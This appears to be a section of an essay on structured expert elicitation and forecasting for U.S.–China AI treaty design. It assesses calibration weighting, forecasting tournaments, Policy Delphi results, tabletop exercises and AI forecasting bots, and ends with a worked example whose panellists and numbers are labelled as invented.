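Two hypothetical officials each answer ten test questions. The truth falls outside the first official's range twice, once on each side. In the other eight answers, it falls above the official's middle value four times and below it four times, which gives a calibration score of 0.83. The truth falls outside the second official's range six times, three on each side, and the other four answers split evenly, for a score of 0.0018. Even if the second official's information score is twice as high, the first gets 99.6 percent of the total weight.

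*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) criticises the method because it often gives weight to very few experts, and in many cases gives all of it to one. A designer who interviewed 20 former officials and used this method might therefore end up with the opinion of only one of them. The usual calculation also assumes that the experts' judgements are independent.

In the main result supporting Cooke's method, Cooke and a colleague found that its weights did better than equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. But they measured success by multiplying calibration by information, the same formula that sets the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that this may have favoured the method automatically.

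Good test questions are also hard to find. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* describes a project on the spread of an oyster parasite that combined IDEA with 15 test questions for 18 experts. Two international specialists helped write the questions and so couldn't join the panel. A field as small as U.S.–China AI diplomacy would suffer more from losing two of its best-informed people. An analyst could ask practitioners how many agreements in Koremenos's sample provide for monitoring, but someone who knows that might still misjudge the Chinese leadership. Equal weights are safer until practitioners have a track record on questions closer to the ones designers care about.

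### Training, teams and averaging

The Good Judgment Project tested several ways to improve forecasting at once. Starting in September 2011, it competed in a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency that serves U.S. intelligence. The tournament had 100 to 150 questions a year on world events. The project recruited several thousand volunteers, most of them not specialists, and won the first two seasons by a wide margin. Its best forecasters were reportedly 30 percent more accurate than intelligence officers with access to classified information. If so, selection, practice and feedback may improve accuracy more than access to classified information does on questions that resolve within about a year.

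The project randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions so it could measure what improved their forecasts. Tetlock later wrote that a tutorial of about an hour improved accuracy by roughly 10 percent over a year. The tutorial covered base rates and common biases, while Friedman's two-minute graph taught officials only general caution. *Not So Fast*, an article from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, reports that teams consistently outperformed individuals in its randomised trials. The company sells team forecasts, but random assignment makes this better evidence than most research on groups.

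The tournament results seem to conflict with Kertzer's finding that groups are as biased as individuals. One likely reason is that tournament teams received scores on dozens of questions and could learn whose reasoning to trust. A working group of former officials that meets once gets no such feedback.

The project's method of combining forecasts needs more care. It gave extra weight to people with better records and then often pushed the average away from 50 percent. One way to do this replaces the average p with

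pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a is greater than 1. If a is 2, an average of 20 percent becomes about 6 percent. This makes sense when each forecaster holds a different piece of evidence, because each would be more confident if they knew what the others knew. It makes no sense for 20 practitioners who all have the same piece. Since a group with highly correlated errors is worth only two or three independent experts, a designer should leave its average alone.

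### What European experts wanted and expected

In 2024, a team led by the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki ran a Policy Delphi on AI governance, a version of Delphi that aims to map disagreement instead of reducing it. The team invited 203 specialists in European policy and got answers from 29, including officials, academics, think-tank staff and a few people from industry (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025, *Governing rapid technological change*).

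Panellists separately rated how likely and how desirable each of several statements was. One statement was that strong global governance of AI, through treaties or international bodies, would exist by the end of the decade. Eighteen of 21 panellists found this desirable, but only six of 22 thought it likely. Eight chose the middle of the scale, and eight thought it unlikely.

| Statement | Desirable | Likely |
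|---|---|---|
| Strong global AI governance by the end of the decade | 86% | 27% |
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up in the next ten years | 0% | 81% |
| Severe safety restrictions on ever larger models in the next few years | 48% | 9% |

Ojanen and colleagues call the difference a "desirability-probability gap". It is a good reason to ask experts both what they want and what they expect. The two American surveys of 2026 didn't pair the questions this way. The gap also shows that these experts did not simply predict what they wanted, although it can't show whether their predictions were right.

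As with CFR's treaty question, nobody can score the result, because the 27 percent is only the share of panellists who chose "likely" or "very likely". The study's labels for agreement can also mislead. On severe restrictions, nine panellists chose "unlikely" or something close to it, and nine chose the middle. The study labels this a "high" consensus of "neutral to unlikely", although half of them did not call restrictions unlikely.

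The procedure also differed considerably from a classical Delphi. Only 12 people took part in both rounds, newcomers could join in the second, and nobody revised their first answers. Ojanen and colleagues wanted a wide range of views, but this design means the study can't show whether feedback made anyone more accurate. They write that later events have borne out the forecast about restrictions on large models. In June 2026, however, the U.S. government suspended foreigners' access to two such models, and it is unclear from the statement whether that would count as a severe restriction.

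### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, participants play governments or agencies while a facilitator takes them through a scenario. The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 such exercises for *AI 2027*, the scenario it published before Plan A. Organisers of AI exercises often invite current and former national security officials. Unlike any survey, an exercise requires these officials to find out, in a few hours, who is allowed to make a decision, what they would need to know first, and which colleague would object.

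Exercises are good at finding gaps in a plan. If the people playing the Commerce Department and the Pentagon each assume that the other would receive foreign inspectors, a treaty designer has learned something useful. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that defence planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. Exercises are well suited to that kind of preparation.

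Such exercises are much weaker evidence of what governments would do. Twenty people in one exercise react to the same script and to each other, so their decision is closer to one observation than to 20. If former American officials play the Chinese leadership, the result shows what Americans expect of China, which is the belief the designer wanted to check. A vivid scenario can also make its events seem more likely, as happened when Tetlock's foxes imagined the break-up of Canada. Green's role-players predicted the outcomes of real conflicts well, but none of the six disputes in Green's first study was between governments.

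Organisers could learn more from exercises by repeating them with one detail changed. Suppose 12 groups play the same negotiation, and in six of them, chosen at random, Beijing has already let foreign experts into a data centre. If five of those six groups accept inspections and only one of the others does, the difference is probably real. If Beijing's step had no effect, a gap that large in that direction would appear only about 4 percent of the time. The participants would still only be playing officials, but the results would show which concession changes their minds. Asking them privately for probability estimates before and after the exercise would show how far the scenario itself had changed those estimates.

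### AI forecasters as an outside check

AI systems now forecast well enough to provide a second opinion. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier, they had led by 20 points. Choosing the right bots still matters, because a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

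The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July, using different questions. Good Judgment objects that the institute compared new AI systems with answers superforecasters gave in 2024, mostly while working alone. That is a fair criticism of ForecastBench, and the institute acknowledges the age of its baseline. The criticism doesn't apply to Wilson's comparison, in which the people and the bots forecast in the same season.

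Good Judgment's other objection, that a bot may just copy the market, matters more for treaty designers. One older model, GPT-4.5, gave forecasts that correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. A bot that copies the market adds nothing to the market's forecast. On AI treaties, a bot would find few markets but a great deal of commentary from Washington think tanks, and it might restate the designers' informal consensus as a number. A bot is a better check if its operators make it list its sources and base rates.

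Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) compares political scientists' forecasts with those of Metaculus users and three AI forecasters. The group, which monitors American democracy, asked 568 political scientists about six possible events, using the exact wording and fine print of the Metaculus questions. Past surveys had shown that the political scientists tend to be too pessimistic, so the group also published a version of their forecasts corrected for that tendency. Nobody could make the same correction to policy professionals' forecasts about AI treaties, because those professionals have no comparable record.

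The AI forecasting bots were especially good at noticing that an event had already happened. Metaculus users gave a 7 percent chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post. Two bots gave 99 and 100 percent because a former vice admiral had already filed to run for Congress, and Metaculus then resolved the question as "yes". In other cases, the bots counted events that Bright Line Watch thought did not qualify. Running a draft question past several bots is therefore an easy way to find loopholes before asking busy former officials to answer it.

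### "Washington will never accept inspections"

An example with invented numbers shows how these methods could turn a common remark into evidence. As it stands, nobody can score the claim. "Washington" could mean the president, the Senate or the AI companies' lobbyists, "inspections" could mean anything from a guided tour to a permanent foreign presence, and "never" has no deadline. A usable version would be:

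*Will the U.S. government sign, by 31 December 2030, a written agreement with China that lets foreign inspectors enter at least one American data centre used to train frontier AI?*

The fine print should state that company tours and remote monitoring don't count, that no Senate vote is required, and that three named people will settle any dispute. Rowe and Wright cite a 1940 survey that shows why such detail matters. In it, 96 percent of Americans said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22 percent did when the question specified letting radicals hold meetings.

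The question still mixes American reluctance with Chinese reluctance, so the designer splits it into three:

1. Will the two governments open formal negotiations on binding limits for frontier AI by the end of 2028?
2. If they do, will Beijing publicly accept reciprocal inspections by the end of 2029?
3. If it does, will the U.S. government sign by the end of 2030?

Only the third question is about what Washington would accept. Six people first see Friedman's graph, then answer privately, giving a range, a reason and a source for each estimate. Half see the third question worded as "sign" and half as "refuse to sign", because wording affects the answer. The table shows their best estimates, all converted to the chance of signing.

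| Invented panellist | Talks open | Beijing accepts | Washington signs | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former diplomat | 40% | 20% | 30% | 2.4% |
| Former White House official | 30% | 10% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Former weapons inspector | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Senate aide | 40% | 20% | 5% | 0.4% |
| AI company's head of security | 50% | 30% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Forecaster with a good record | 30% | 30% | 45% | 4.1% |
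| Average | 40% | 25% | 25% | 3.1% |

On these numbers, an agreement by this route is very unlikely, and someone who had said "never" would probably turn out to be right. But "never" is a poor description of American policy, because the panel gives Washington a one in four chance of signing if Beijing accepts inspections first. As a check, each panellist should also estimate the chance of the whole event directly. If the Senate aide says 10 percent, the aide has to explain the gap between that and 0.4 percent, perhaps by naming a route to an agreement that the three steps leave out.

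Next, the panel discusses the third question, on which its members disagree most. The inspector explains how a site can cover sensitive equipment during a visit, and the Senate aide explains how a committee could withhold the money. In the second round, the estimates become 25, 15, 40, 10, 15 and 45 percent. The average is still 25, but the range has narrowed from 5–50 to 10–45. Six people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 provide about as much information as 2.4 independent experts, so the designer should keep both ranges and shouldn't treat the narrower one as a large gain in knowledge.

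The panel's range can be used in RAND's race model, where a country should hold back only if the chance that its rival will do the same is above g/c, the advantage of racing alone divided by the loss from a catastrophe. Count signing as holding back, and suppose that Beijing shares the panel's view of Washington. If g is 20 and c is 100, Beijing should sign only if it thinks the chance that Washington will sign is above 20 percent. The panel's average of 25 percent is above that threshold, but three of the six panellists are below it in both rounds. The designer should therefore look for more evidence on this estimate before relying on the model's answer. If c were 25, the threshold would be 80 percent, far above every panellist's estimate, and the designer would not need to settle whether the figure is 10 or 45.

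### Scoring what is rare or far away

On the final question, a sceptic can fairly object that structured elicitation only produces a tidier guess, since nobody will know the answer before 2030 and a single treaty can't show whether a 3 percent forecast was any good. Sarma and colleagues, who used language models to draft most of their RAND report, say that forecasts about advanced AI have a similar problem, because too few have been resolved to measure anyone's calibration. They recommend conditional questions and triggers for reassessment, tied to things people can observe.

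On inspections, the panel could forecast whether Congress will authorise any visit by foreign inspectors to an American data centre by the end of 2027. It could also forecast whether, by then, an outside auditor under the White House accord will get physical access to one, and whether Beijing will admit a foreign expert to a Chinese data centre. Panellists would have their first scores within about a year, and those who did badly would have reason to be less sure of their forecasts for 2030.

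The panel should also decide in advance how far each event would move its estimate. Suppose it gives Congress a 40 percent chance of authorising a visit by the end of 2027 if Washington is willing to sign, and a 5 percent chance if it isn't. If the panel starts with a 25 percent estimate that Washington is willing, an authorisation should raise that estimate to about 73 percent. If the deadline passes without one, the estimate should fall only to about 17 percent. Writing these numbers down beforehand makes it harder for either side to explain the result away.

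Researchers can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true, so they can't score the third question if Beijing never accepts inspections. They can work around this by asking many conditional questions about different negotiations. If each of 40 conditions has a 25 percent chance of coming true, they can expect to score about ten forecasts. Conditional questions are also hard to answer. When Bright Line Watch asked what would follow if certain events occurred, one AI forecaster's written reasoning showed that it had failed to assume the event. The group also suspected that its human experts were too pessimistic on these questions, but it had no earlier answers of this kind to use in correcting them.

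A conditional forecast doesn't necessarily describe cause and effect, either. Beijing might accept inspections because an AI disaster had frightened both governments, and the same disaster would make Washington more willing to sign. The panel's 25 percent estimate includes such cases. A diplomat who wants to know whether an early Chinese concession would persuade Washington to sign should ask for a separate estimate that assumes no disaster.

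It is also unclear how well skill at one-year questions carries over to ten-year ones. Someone who correctly predicts a committee vote in 2027 may know the committee well but have no special insight into what a new president would sign in 2030. Researchers could test this by having the same practitioners forecast events one, three and five years ahead, then checking whether the best one-year forecasters also do best at the longer ranges. Until then, a good short-term record is a reason to give a practitioner somewhat more weight on the long-term question, though a bad record is a stronger reason to give them less.
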